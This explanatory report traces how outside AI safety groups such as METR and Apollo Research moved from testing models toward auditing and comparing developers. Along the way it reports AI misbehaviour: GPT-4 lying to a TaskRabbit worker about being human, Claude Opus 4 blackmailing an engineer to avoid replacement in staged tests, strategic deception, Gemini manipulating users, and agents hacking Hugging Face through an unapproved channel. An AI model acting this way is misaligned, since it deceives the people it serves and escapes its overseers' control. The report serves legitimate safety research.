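# How outside AI safety organizations moved toward comparing developers and auditing their claims

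## What did outside safety organizations do before developers took up the same work?

A few companies, known as developers or labs, train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A much smaller group of organizations, which no developer owns or runs, studies the risks of those models. Much of the early work of these outside safety organizations was testing whether new models could do something dangerous, sometimes before their public release. Within about two years, the developers had their own staff running similar tests. The outside organizations have since put more effort into work that a company is less likely to do for itself, such as comparing its models with a rival's or looking for flaws in its own safety claims.

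METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures how much AI models can do without human help. Apollo Research, in London, tests whether models deceive their developers and users. FAR.AI, another Californian nonprofit, studies how AI systems fail under deliberate attack. In November 2023, the British and American governments each created an AI safety institute to test models. They have since renamed these the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, respectively.

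A third-party evaluation is a test of a model by someone other than its developer. An audit checks what a developer claims or does against evidence or a standard, often using information the public cannot see. For example, an outsider who gives a model forty tasks and reports the score is evaluating the model, while one who reads internal records to find out whether the developer's own forty tasks were hard enough is auditing the developer.

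Two kinds of company document matter throughout this report. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and safeguards. Fortune (2025) noted that Google and OpenAI had been criticized in spring 2025 for publishing cards late or not at all. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company will not deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of a dangerous ability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the "Critical" level, it requires safeguards even during development. OpenAI decides internally what counts as sufficient. A group of its leaders makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

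### The first tests, 2023

The list of evaluations on METR's website begins on March 17, 2023, with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. METR was then called ARC Evals, a team within the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC). Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, led the team.

The team wanted to know whether a model could replicate autonomously, meaning that it could copy itself to a new server, earn the money to pay for it, and keep running with nobody in charge. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview, Barnes explained that they chose this danger over others because the damage from most technologies tends to be limited by the need for a person to decide each time to use them. That limit doesn't apply to an AI system that seeks power and runs without a person involved. The team therefore set a deliberately cautious threshold, which a model would cross if it could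 plausibly replicate assuming no human tried to stop it.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), ARC wrapped GPT-4 in a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing before acting, and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC tested whether this program, given a rented cloud server, a little money and an account for a language-model service, could make more money, set up copies of itself and become harder to shut down. ARC broke this into smaller tasks, including carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiring a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. In the TaskRabbit task, which became famous, GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it was a person with a vision impairment.

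According to Barnes, most of the work went into elicitation, which means getting the model to show the most it can do. GPT-4 had no good way to browse the internet, so a person did the browsing and clicked where the model directed. Sometimes the testers had the model produce several options and chose the most promising one. Sometimes they corrected a made-up fact to see whether the model would then succeed or whether its reasoning had a deeper flaw. These methods substituted for fine-tuning, or extra training on examples of the task, which the team could not do on GPT-4 at the time. Even with this help, the model made some basic mistakes. When asked to run a phishing campaign, it planned to send the email before building the website that the email linked to.

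ARC concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* acknowledges that ARC never had the version OpenAI released, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. Both improvements were relevant to what had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgment would require testing the final model and letting ARC do its own fine-tuning. Without that fine-tuning, a model may fail the tests even if it could be made to pass them.

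In December 2023 the team published a fuller set of tests. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) gave 12 tasks to agents built on GPT-4 and Claude, and the agents completed only the easiest. According to METR, the team announced its split from its parent organization in September 2023 and took its new name that December. On its old home page, ARC Evals, as the team was then called, had already raised the idea of going beyond testing to certify companies that met voluntary safety standards.

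These tests measured what a model could do. Barnes left for later most of the question of whether it would try to do harm. A model that says it loves humanity might still misbehave on a prompt nobody tried, or it might detect that it was being tested and give the answers that would get it released. Barnes did sketch one experiment on the second problem. Researchers would train a model to be deceptive in a hidden stream of reasoning and pleasant in a visible one, then give it to a developer who could see and train on only the visible stream. If the hidden deception remained after that training, nobody should trust the training method.

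Apollo Research started in May 2023 to work solely on deception. In its founding announcement, it defined the problem as a model that appears aligned with its makers' goals while secretly pursuing others. The founders expected sufficiently capable models to fool every test of outward behavior, so they planned to combine such tests with interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. They also planned to offer developers external audits. They described their approach as narrower and deeper than ARC's, but argued that a second team would be worth having even if it did the same work as ARC, because two somewhat independent groups are less likely to make the same mistakes.

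In its first year, Apollo Research gave a demonstration at the British government's AI Safety Summit in which a language model under pressure deceived its user (Apollo Research, 2024). The British institute then hired Apollo to build tests for deception. Apollo also attacked OpenAI's fine-tuning service before its release to find weaknesses. It advised one developer on the part of its safety framework that dealt with deceptive models, an early case of an outsider helping a company take up the kind of work the outsider did.

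### Developers build their own tests

Developers had always done some of their own testing. For GPT-4, OpenAI built its own measurements for hate speech and advice on self-harm, and brought in more than 50 outside experts to probe the model. It left testing for autonomous replication to ARC. In October 2023, seven months after GPT-4's release, OpenAI announced its own Preparedness team, whose list of dangers included "autonomous replication and adaptation".

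OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports results on replication tasks much like ARC's, such as loading an open-source language model on a cloud account. GPT-4o completed some of the steps but succeeded in none of 100 trials. It also failed all ten trials on machine-learning tasks that OpenAI had taken from METR. This report uses the term "developer entry" for cases like this one, in which a developer's own staff start doing safety work that outsiders did first.

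Outside testing continued after developers began their own. Fourteen of the fifteen evaluation reports on METR's list came after OpenAI set up its Preparedness team, including one on GPT-4o and one on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

Developers began testing for deception and hidden goals later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published that May, contains what the company called its first detailed alignment assessment. Anthropic's staff used staged scenarios, automated interviews and reviews of the model's behavior during training to look for hidden goals, attempts to sabotage safeguards, and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in a test). In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails implying that a newer system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair.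 It tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs, even when the emails described the replacement as sharing its values. Anthropic had built the scenario so that the model could only blackmail or accept its replacement, so the figure is a poor guide to its behavior in ordinary use. The assessment does show that a developer was by then willing to test its own product for such behavior and publish the results.

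By October 2025 Anthropic had gone from running tests to making a complete argument about a model's risk. Its pilot sabotage risk report (Anthropic, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of Claude Opus 4's own misaligned actions contributing significantly to a later catastrophe. The argument rested mainly on three claims: the model was unreliable on complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, it was bad at hiding what it had done, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations. METR and a separate team within Anthropic reviewed the argument.

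Some people outside the labs had hoped developers would take on more of this work. In 2023 Barnes wanted labs to do more to argue that their models fell below the danger threshold, with evaluators later checking whether the labs' predictions had come true. The founders of Apollo Research wanted the burden of proof to move to developers, as in medicine and aviation, where the maker has to show that a product is safe. It would therefore be odd to count every case of developers taking up the work as a loss for the outside organizations, though it does change the value of their next test.

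### What an outsider's test adds

The value of outside work is usually measured by its counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If an outside group finishes a test for hidden goals in January, and the developer would have had an equally good test of its own in May, the group has made the test available four months sooner. That may matter a good deal if the developer releases two models in those months, but very little if it releases none. The group's independence can also add value, even when the two tests are identical, because people may believe a result from an outsider that they would doubt from the company selling the model.

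Nobody can observe whether the developer would still have published its test in May if the outside organization had never existed. The four-month estimate is too low if the developer built its test only because the outsider had shown that such a test was possible, and too high if the developer had been running the test privately since the previous autumn. Publication dates alone cannot show which is true. In the extreme case, called absorption, developers do so much of the work themselves that the outside organization adds little.

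Anthropic contracted Apollo to examine an early version of Claude Opus 4, to reduce the risk of blind spots in its own assessment. Apollo reported that this version engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied, and advised against deploying it internally or externally. By Anthropic's account, the findings "largely mirrored" what its staff had already seen. The company attributed most of the behavior to the early version's readiness to obey harmful instructions, which it had not yet fixed when Apollo ran its tests.

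This account comes from Anthropic, though. Even if it is accurate, Apollo could still compare the model with others it had tested and put a flat recommendation against deployment on record. The overlap is also less reassuring because Anthropic did not have results from Apollo's tests on the final model. Anthropic judged from its own similar scenarios that the final model behaved roughly like others already in use. Apollo's result therefore applies to a version the public never received, and readers have to rely on Anthropic's judgment about the released one.

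By this measure, outside work matters most where the developer would not have done it, or would have done it in a way that few people trusted. Four kinds of work are the main candidates. The first is cross-developer comparison, which tests or rates several companies' models or practices by one method so that the results can be compared. The second is auditing, which tries to establish whether a developer's safety claim is true. The third is recording whether developers keep the promises they make in safety frameworks and elsewhere. The fourth is providing governments with technical advice and tests that they need but may not want to get from the companies they oversee.

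## Why would a developer leave this work undone?

A developer has the staff to do much of this work itself, and it knows far more about its own models than any outsider does. Apollo Research's essay *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) still gives three reasons to involve outsiders. Developers have little incentive to look for faults that do not hurt the product. Their safety claims rest on private evidence that nobody else can check. And an outside group can build the expertise once and use it at several companies.

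Apollo has a stake here, because the essay argues for a service that Apollo intends to offer. The service, called a training-run assessment, covers a model's training as well as the finished model. But Apollo holds that the same reasons apply to ordinary testing before release.

### Faults that customers never see

Developers already watch training closely, mostly to fix problems with a model's abilities and usefulness. A model that learns to cheat on its training exercises stops picking up useful skills, so engineers have a strong reason to step in. Apollo worries about scheming, the hidden pursuit of unintended goals, which it was founded to study. A model that schemed competently would look fine to customers, so no complaint or lost sale would prompt anyone to investigate. Apollo's impression is that the teams responsible for a model's behavior are already rushed and short of resources,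 and will not search carefully for scheming unless they have to.

Apollo is skeptical of pitching outside reviews to developers as a way to save money, though a reviewer who spots a faulty grading program a few days early could prevent a lot of wasted training. A developer's own engineers are best placed to find the faults it most wants to find. Outsiders matter most where the developer has the least reason to look, so their most valuable work is also the work a developer is least likely to ask for.

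*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader conflict of interest. The company that decides whether a model is too risky to release also wants to release it quickly and beat its competitors, which puts pressure on its safety staff to narrow their tests or approve the model early. (Several of the paper's many authors work at METR or Apollo, and its lead author, Miles Brundage, cofounded a nonprofit that promotes auditing.) The paper points out that the British and American government institutes found safety problems before release, which developers then fixed. This is good evidence that outsiders catch problems, but weaker evidence that poor incentives made developers miss them, because new reviewers will find mistakes in the work of even the best-motivated team.

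Developers do some of this work, however. In its 2025 assessment of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic looked for hidden goals, a fault customers would be unlikely to notice. Apollo acknowledges that developers already review their own training runs to various degrees. So developers have some incentive to look, though a weak one, and will most likely spend too little time searching when a release is due.

### What three companies published, 2022 to 2024

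Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, tried to identify the safety research that developers would neglect. They collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them by topic. They asked whether each topic would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful, and used the answers to predict where company research would grow.

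| Topic | Papers | Expected company effort |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | Little reason to fall |
| Interpretability | 19 | Little reason to fall |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Little reason to fall |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Little reason to fall |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Some growth |
| Honest AI | 3 | Some growth |
| Safety by design, such as formal proofs | 2 | Likely to stay low |
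| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Some growth |
| Model organisms (models deliberately built to misbehave, for study) | 1 | Likely to stay low |
| Safety of many AI systems interacting | 0 | Likely to stay low |
| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0 | Some growth |

The reasons for the low forecasts differ by topic. A company that builds a deceptive model for study may alarm the public, encourage new regulation, and create a record that it knew about a danger, which could count against it in court. When several companies' systems interact and cause harm, it may be unclear whom to blame, so each company has less reason to prevent the harm. Safety by design is long-term, uncertain work that would do little for current products.

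The study is a limited measure of effort because it could not count unpublished work and, as Delaney and colleagues acknowledged, its search missed relevant DeepMind research on interacting systems. They also left the values of company leaders and staff out of the analysis, but noted that Anthropic had pioneered model organisms and might keep working on them against its commercial incentives.

The study's counts are out of date. It found three papers each on honesty and power-seeking, but that was before Anthropic's 2025 assessment and its later report on sabotage risk, both of which dealt with deception and hidden goals. The study predicted growth in this area because companies would take more interest in power-seeking once models became capable enough to show it. Two reports from one developer are too few to test that prediction, and a new count would be needed to show whether the three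 topics with low forecasts stayed neglected.

The study's advice on safety evaluations has held up better because it does not depend on how many papers companies write. Delaney and colleagues found that companies had good reasons to develop these evaluations, but still recommended that governments and philanthropists support outside work, however much the companies did. A company that writes its own test can make it easy to pass, so even when many company researchers work on a topic, there can still be no check that outsiders have reason to believe.

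### Claims that outsiders cannot check

A developer that searches its training records thoroughly and finds no sign of scheming at any stage can announce the result, but it cannot publish the records, which contain some of its most valuable secrets. Apollo proposes that an independent reviewer read the records in confidence and publish only the conclusion.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much this could be worth. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Before any test, a reader gives a safety claim a probability of 0.8 of being true. A true claim passes a test with probability 0.95. A false claim passes the developer's own test with probability 0.6. After the developer reports a pass, the reader's belief is

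(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.76 / 0.88 ≈ 0.86.

Now let an independent group run a test that a false claim passes with probability only 0.2. After a pass, the belief is

(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.76 / 0.80 = 0.95.

The remaining doubt falls from about 14% to 5%. True claims do equally well on both tests, so the whole gain comes from catching more false ones.

The figure of 0.6 can reflect a reader's uncertainty about the developer's test rather than a flaw in it. A reader who cannot see how the developer tested its model might think it equally likely that the test lets through 20% of false claims, as the independent test does, or all of them, which averages to 60%. A developer could therefore run a test as good as the independent one and still leave this reader at 0.86.

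By the same logic, the figure of 0.2 applies only if the outside test is demanding. Brundage and colleagues found that in December 2025 most outside evaluators had only the access an ordinary user has. Someone who can only type questions to a finished model would have difficulty exposing a false claim about its training. If false claims also pass the outsider's test 60% of the time, independence adds nothing. Readers may also trust the result less if the evaluator depends on the developer for money.

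An independent test is also more useful when readers start with serious doubts about the developer's claim. If their starting belief is already 0.99, a pass on the developer's test raises it to about 0.994 and a pass on the independent test raises it to about 0.998, which would rarely change a decision.

### The cost of building a test five times

Apollo's remaining reason is that understanding how scheming arises probably takes some different skills from building a good product. An outside group could gather people with those skills and spread their work across several developers.

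Suppose a test costs 10 to build and 1 to run (the numbers are invented). Five developers that each build and run their own version pay 5 × (10 + 1) = 55. One outsider that builds the test once and runs it at all five pays 10 + (5 × 1) = 15. The saving of 40 comes from not building the same test four more times. With a single developer there is no saving, because either party pays 11, and an outsider with only one cooperative customer can't use its expertise elsewhere. This is why Apollo says that outside assessments must become the norm.

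Evaluators need access to training runs to learn how to assess them, but developers are reluctant to open their most sensitive systems to people without that experience. Apollo suggests starting with small pilots, for instance on old training runs whose secrets have lost some of their value.

The example also leaves out the cost of learning how each developer's systems work. If that costs the outsider 8 per company, its total rises to 55 and the saving disappears. Apollo concedes that developers have much more context on their own training than an outsider could realistically acquire. The cost argument is therefore strongest for standard tasks that an evaluator can run the same way on any model, and weakest for detailed reviews of training, where the arguments about incentives and credibility are strongest.

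Developers could also share costs without an independent body by passing tests to one another. OpenAI has already run tasks that METR wrote, so tests can move between organizations. But an outsider that works with several companies can also compare them. Brundage and colleagues expect such auditors to notice problems that recur across companies and to carry good safeguards from one to the next. Without shared assessments, they argue, a weakness common to the whole industry may stay hidden until something fails.

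### Publishing only the wins

A developer can also mislead people with accurate comparisons by publishing only the favorable ones, which economists call selective disclosure. A company might test its model against a rival's on twenty measures of safety, do better on seven, and publish only those seven. Each result would be accurate, but a reader who saw seven wins and no losses would get a false impression of how the two models compare.

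According to a well-known argument, staying silent about quality should not benefit a seller. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of closed boxes that could each hold up to 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet about the number but may not lie. If the seller labels a box "at least six", buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. If there is no label, they should assume the box is empty. Knowing this, the seller does best to state the true number.

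The same reasoning works with several sellers. Suppose three developers would score 90, 60 and 30 on a safety test, and buyers know the three scores but not which company has which. If all three stay silent, buyers expect a 60 from each. The best developer gains by publishing its 90. Buyers then expect a 45 from each of the other two, so the middle one publishes its 60, and everyone can work out that the last is a 30. Economists call this unraveling. If it worked for AI, outsiders would have much less need to compare developers, because everyone could read a missing result as a bad one.

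It depends on conditions that AI developers mostly do not meet. One condition is that buyers can check what the seller tells them. Grossman contrasted the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the world's best at treating ulcers. A claim that a model has no hidden goals is more like the doctor's claim, hard to check. For such qualities, Grossman proposed a guarantee against something easy to observe, such as a car breaking down. A guarantee works less well against a catastrophe, and Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers already refuse to cover harm from AI.

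Buyers must also know that the seller has the information. The apple seller has obviously counted the apples, but a developer that publishes nothing may never have run the test, so buyers can't tell whether it is withholding a bad result or has no result. A developer can also choose not to run the test. Delaney and colleagues describe the legal risk of being on record as knowing about a danger, which gives it some reason to make that choice.

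Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, set out another condition for full disclosure, which is that the buyer can detect when the seller is holding something back. Outsiders generally do not know how many comparisons a developer has run. Milgrom also showed that if a buyer has time to take in only some of the facts, the seller may report just the most favorable ones. The buyer correctly assumes that every unreported fact is no better than the worst reported one, but does not learn how much worse it is. In the example of the twenty comparisons, even a suspicious reader cannot tell whether the company lost the other thirteen narrowly or badly.

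Many buyers will be less suspicious than that. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, modeled a single seller whose product might have a harmful effect that only some buyers have thought of. The seller is less likely to disclose when more buyers are unaware of the possible effect. Few people choosing a chatbot are likely to ask whether it schemed during training.

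Finally, a developer may have an innocent reason for not publishing. Details of a safeguard may help attackers defeat it, and other results may give away trade secrets. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) treats these obstacles as a cost of disclosure that outsiders cannot observe. When that cost is uncertain, firms may even disclose unfavorable news systematically. The theory therefore does not imply that developers will publish only flattering results, and Anthropic, for example, published its unflattering blackmail result.

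In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) reviewed research on other industries, mainly health care, education and finance, and found that unraveling often fails to happen there too. They concluded that this creates a need for third parties, whose standard measurements also make sellers easy to compare.

An outside organization can supply some of the conditions readers need to draw conclusions from a missing result. If it announces a fixed list of tests, applies the list to every developer and names those that refuse, readers know which results to expect. Critics could spot the late and missing system cards of spring 2025 because they had come to expect one with each major model.

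### Pressure from customers, courts and reputation

All of this may underestimate how much a developer stands to gain from careful safety work. Brundage and colleagues argue that a credible audit should help a developer sell to large companies and government agencies, which hesitate to buy systems they cannot assess. The audit would also be evidence of reasonable care if someone later sued over a harm, and insurers could offer better terms to companies that use audited models. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage adds that investors could check a company's safety and security before investing.

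Outside testing has precedents in other industries. According to Dranove and Jin, American fire insurers set up the forerunner of Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical devices for a fee. Makers of good devices had a reason to pay even without a law requiring it, because a favorable report set them apart from inferior competitors.

These pressures do not all lead to the same kind of work. A developer's reputation suffers mostly from faults that people can see. Delaney and colleagues cite the launch of Microsoft's Bing Chat, when an alter ego called Sydney threatened users and embarrassed the company. The risk of such embarrassment gives a developer a strong reason to prevent strange or offensive replies, but much less reason to look for a hidden goal that has had no visible effects. Liability can encourage careful testing, but it can also discourage a company from documenting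 dangers that it might later have to explain in court.

Customer demand is the best reason to expect more of this work. But a customer who doubts a developer's word will want someone else to check it, so the developer would hire an auditor rather than use its own staff. The fire insurers' laboratory was likewise separate from the manufacturers whose products it tested. Commercial pressure could therefore produce a lot of outside checking, though nonprofits such as METR and Apollo might not be the ones to do it.

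A single developer also has less to gain from this work than the industry as a whole. Brundage and colleagues cite the Three Mile Island nuclear accident to argue that one serious failure can set back even the safer companies in an industry. A developer that pays the full cost of a thorough audit can still be hurt by the mistakes of a rival that skipped one. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, participation in outside assessments was still voluntary and came mostly from a few developers.

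## What have outside organizations changed, and was it a response to the developers?

METR and Apollo Research have both moved from testing finished models toward examining the companies that make them. Older tests stopped giving clear answers, and developers became willing to let outsiders see more. These two causes probably mattered more than developers building their own testing teams and leaving outsiders the work they would not do themselves. METR kept its old work when it added the new, and Apollo planned part of its change before any developer had published a comparable assessment of its own.

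### METR moves from models to companies

In 2024 METR did not want to be seen as an auditor. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it wrote that its top priority was the science of evaluation and that it could succeed at this without auditing anyone. It wanted to design tests that a government, another outside group or a developer's own staff could run. It also denied having audited GPT-4 or Claude. It had worked on those models under confidentiality agreements, with no right to share its findings outside the companies, and nobody had formally expected the results to affect a release.

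METR did not rule out doing more outside evaluation. It listed factors that would influence the decision, including whether governments required developers to give access, whether developers wanted to work with METR, whether METR could hire enough people without weakening its research, and how well other evaluators did the job. The list was open-ended, but it did not include competition from developers' own testing teams. Because METR wrote the list before changing course, it is a better guide to METR's motives than an explanation written afterward.

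In the summer of 2025, METR was still mostly studying what individual models could do. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August mainly covered an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release and an experiment in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools. In a new step, METR did some of an auditor's work in the GPT-5 evaluation by using a checklist of questions to ask OpenAI for evidence the public could not see. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

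Three months later, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November went much further. It announced that METR would regularly assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole, then combine these assessments into a public picture of the entire industry. In May 2026 METR published a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI participated.

The change is also visible in the list of updates that METR has kept since June 2023. The first reviews of a developer's own risk analysis appear in October 2025. By November 5, 2026, METR had listed six such reviews, five of them of Anthropic's reports. By then, METR staff had also spent time at Anthropic and OpenAI attacking the systems those companies use to monitor their AI agents.

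In August 2026 METR also began investigating incidents. AI agents at OpenAI had spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and had used a shared message board that nobody had approved to coordinate the attack. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organization, worked on METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

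METR never stopped testing new models, though, so its programme has grown more than it has moved.

### Apollo Research turns to monitoring and deeper access

Apollo Research changed more. When it published its *18-month update* in December 2024, it was still mainly a testing organization and had just tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. It planned to spend the next six months testing what harm a scheming model could do, such as sabotaging AI research inside a company. From about the second quarter of 2025, it planned to turn to control, meaning safeguards that should work even if a model is scheming competently.

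In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced a separate team to build tools for monitoring AI agents, starting with agents that write software. By May it had turned this control work into a product called Watcher, which can block an agent's unwanted actions as they happen or let security staff analyze them later.

Apollo Research also changed its research priorities. According to its *Apollo Update May 2026*, the "Science of Scheming", the study of whether and how scheming will arise in future systems, now came first. Apollo still tested existing models, but as a second priority. Its governance staff expected to spend much of the rest of 2026 on the automation of AI research, especially how people hand over important decisions to AI systems. Apollo also planned an office in Washington.

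Over the same year, Apollo Research asked developers for much more access. After its July essay on training-run assessments, it published three posts in September and October on embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with the same access as an employee. On November 16, it described a pilot at OpenAI with six evaluators over four months. Apollo had a similar aim when it was founded in 2023, though on a smaller scale. It wrote in that year's announcement that some access to a model's internal workings would prove necessary, and that it hoped to work out with developers and regulators how to provide it securely.

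### What happened to Apollo's interpretability work

Interpretability made up half of Apollo's research agenda in 2023, and at the end of 2024 Apollo wanted to do more of it. It complained that most research in the field followed the directions developers were pursuing. It thought an organization outside the companies should improve interpretability methods and look for their flaws, while being less influenced by the industry's choices. Apollo hoped to become that organization and was looking for a large funder.

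The team was still active the next month, when *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the field's unsolved problems. Six of its authors were from Apollo, and others were from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. By June 2025 Lee Sharkey, who had cofounded Apollo and led the team, was listing his affiliation as Goodfire, an interpretability company.

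At Apollo, Sharkey and his colleagues had been developing parameter decomposition, which tries to split a neural network into the simplest set of smaller mechanisms that together explain its behavior. His team at Goodfire works on the same family of methods, according to MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. MATS also lists Lucius Bushnaq, another member of the Apollo team, as a mentor alongside Sharkey. Stefan Heimersheim, who had also worked on these methods at Apollo, joined FAR.AI.

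Apollo's May 2026 update covers research on scheming, monitoring and governance, and mentions no interpretability team. Apollo therefore seems to have given up interpretability as a separate programme, and the timing suggests that Sharkey's departure was a major reason. Apollo gave no reason in either its January or May announcement. Mixed results may also have contributed. Apollo Research (2024) reported that one ambitious new method had produced mostly negative findings in the organization's first year, and in late 2024 Apollo judged its tools for detecting deception too unreliable to use alone.

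This episode fits poorly with the idea that developers drive outsiders away. Apollo knew that developers dominated the field and gave that as a reason to stay. When its researchers left, at least two joined other outside organizations rather than developers.

Goodfire also did not move toward audits and comparisons. It started with interpretability and stayed there, although Delaney and colleagues found that developers publish heavily in that field. Goodfire raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, so competition from developers evidently did not deter investors. Unlike Apollo, Goodfire can do well even if it teaches the leading developers little about their own models, because its partners include Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research organization.

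### FAR.AI and the newcomers

FAR.AI tested whether models would try to persuade people of harmful ideas. It found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, even though it refused when someone made the same request directly. According to Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, Google then built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. FAR.AI is now developing manipulation tests for the European Union's AI Office.

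FAR.AI tested Gemini before Google ran its own test, and FAR.AI then found work with the European AI Office. Founders Pledge attributes that work to the Office's lack of capacity to enforce its rules, so FAR.AI might well have taken it even if Google had done nothing. Google's response also removed only one reason to test Gemini, since someone still had to find out whether other companies' models did the same thing.

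Other organizations started out doing this work, so they did not have to change course. Brundage, who had spent seven years at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote outside audits and develop standards for them. AVERI does not plan to conduct audits itself. Brundage told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, that existing accounting and testing firms or new companies could do that. Another newcomer, Meridian Labs, has taken over Petri, a tool Anthropic developed to test models' behavior.

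AVERI is the clearest case of an organization that exists because of what developers do. Brundage complained that companies test themselves and "kind of write their own rules". More testing by developers does not address that complaint and, if anything, gives an auditor more claims to check.

### Did developers push the outsiders out?

The reasons that METR and Apollo gave at the time are a starting point.

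| Change | Announced | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research: from tests of scheming ability to tests of harm and safeguards | December 2024 | Several models had shown that they could scheme |
| METR: assessments of whole companies | November 2025 | The GPT-5 evaluation was a big step forward and inspired METR to extend it |
| Apollo Research: monitoring products | January 2026 | Growing demand, and a need to work at larger scale |
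| Apollo Research: research on how scheming arises | May 2026 | Tests of current models cannot show what the next generation will do |
| Apollo Research: evaluators inside developers | September 2026 | Tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident |

Neither organization said it made any of these changes because developers had taken over its work. Their silence is only weak evidence against that explanation, since they would have little reason to announce that a developer had made their last project redundant. Both raise money from people who want to fund something useful, and both need developers' cooperation.

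Their behavior is better evidence. METR has kept running its capability tests for three years, even though OpenAI and others began running similar ones. Apollo built a business in agent monitoring, where Anthropic and OpenAI have systems of their own, although it also sells to companies that use AI agents but do not train frontier models. Apollo hopes its published findings will help developers improve their own monitors. If developers were pushing outsiders out, METR should have dropped its tests and Apollo should have avoided monitoring.

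The dates also fit poorly with the idea that outside organizations changed in response to the developers. Apollo intended to audit developers from the start, in May 2023. It announced its move from testing scheming ability to testing safeguards in December 2024, five months before Anthropic published its first detailed alignment assessment. METR's change came later, but Barnes had anticipated part of it. In AXRP's podcast interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (July 2024), Barnes said METR wanted to work on whichever evaluation mattered most to the case that AI systems were safe. For the models of the time, that meant showing that they lacked dangerous abilities. For later ones, Barnes thought it might mean testing their safeguards or their alignment. METR's plan would therefore have led it away from pure capability testing as models improved, whoever else was testing them.

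It is harder to judge whether Apollo was responding to developers when it gave scheming tests a lower priority in May 2026. The change came a year after Anthropic began publishing similar tests, about when an outside organization might be expected to notice that its own results were adding less. Apollo's stated reason was that tests of current models provide little information about future ones, but that would have been just as true in 2024. According to Apollo, the difference was that models had begun to reason extensively about oversight during training, which gave researchers natural examples to study. Developers' entry into this kind of testing could also have contributed without anyone recording it as a reason.

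Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, has come closest to discussing the question directly. In a personal essay, *The case for AGI safety products* (2026), he wrote that developers will probably not cover all safety research because they are racing one another. He added that even if they covered more of it, independent groups would still be useful because they could contribute extra tools and have purer incentives. Hobbhahn therefore considers what developers leave undone when deciding where an outsider can help. But he was arguing for building products, and developers already work in several of the fields he recommended, including evaluations and interpretability.

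Developers have influenced METR's work more directly by giving it something to review, such as the risk reports that Anthropic started writing and METR assessed. In 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, which it calls a Responsible Scaling Policy, to include regular risk reports and more outside review. The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite had helped METR develop the original idea of such policies in 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the changes, the employee welcomed "the move toward external review" and presented the new version mainly as a correction of design flaws. METR's workload grew because Anthropic did more of its own safety analysis. So far, this effect is largely confined to Anthropic.

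### Tests that stopped working

METR would have needed new methods even if no developer had ever hired a safety team. It is best known for its time horizon, which measures how long a software task an AI system can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. The organization's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February reports that even METR's newly expanded set of tasks was nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of them. METR's experiment with programmers had also become unreliable, because some declined to take part or held back the tasks on which they expected AI to save the most time. The raw results therefore probably understated how much AI helped.

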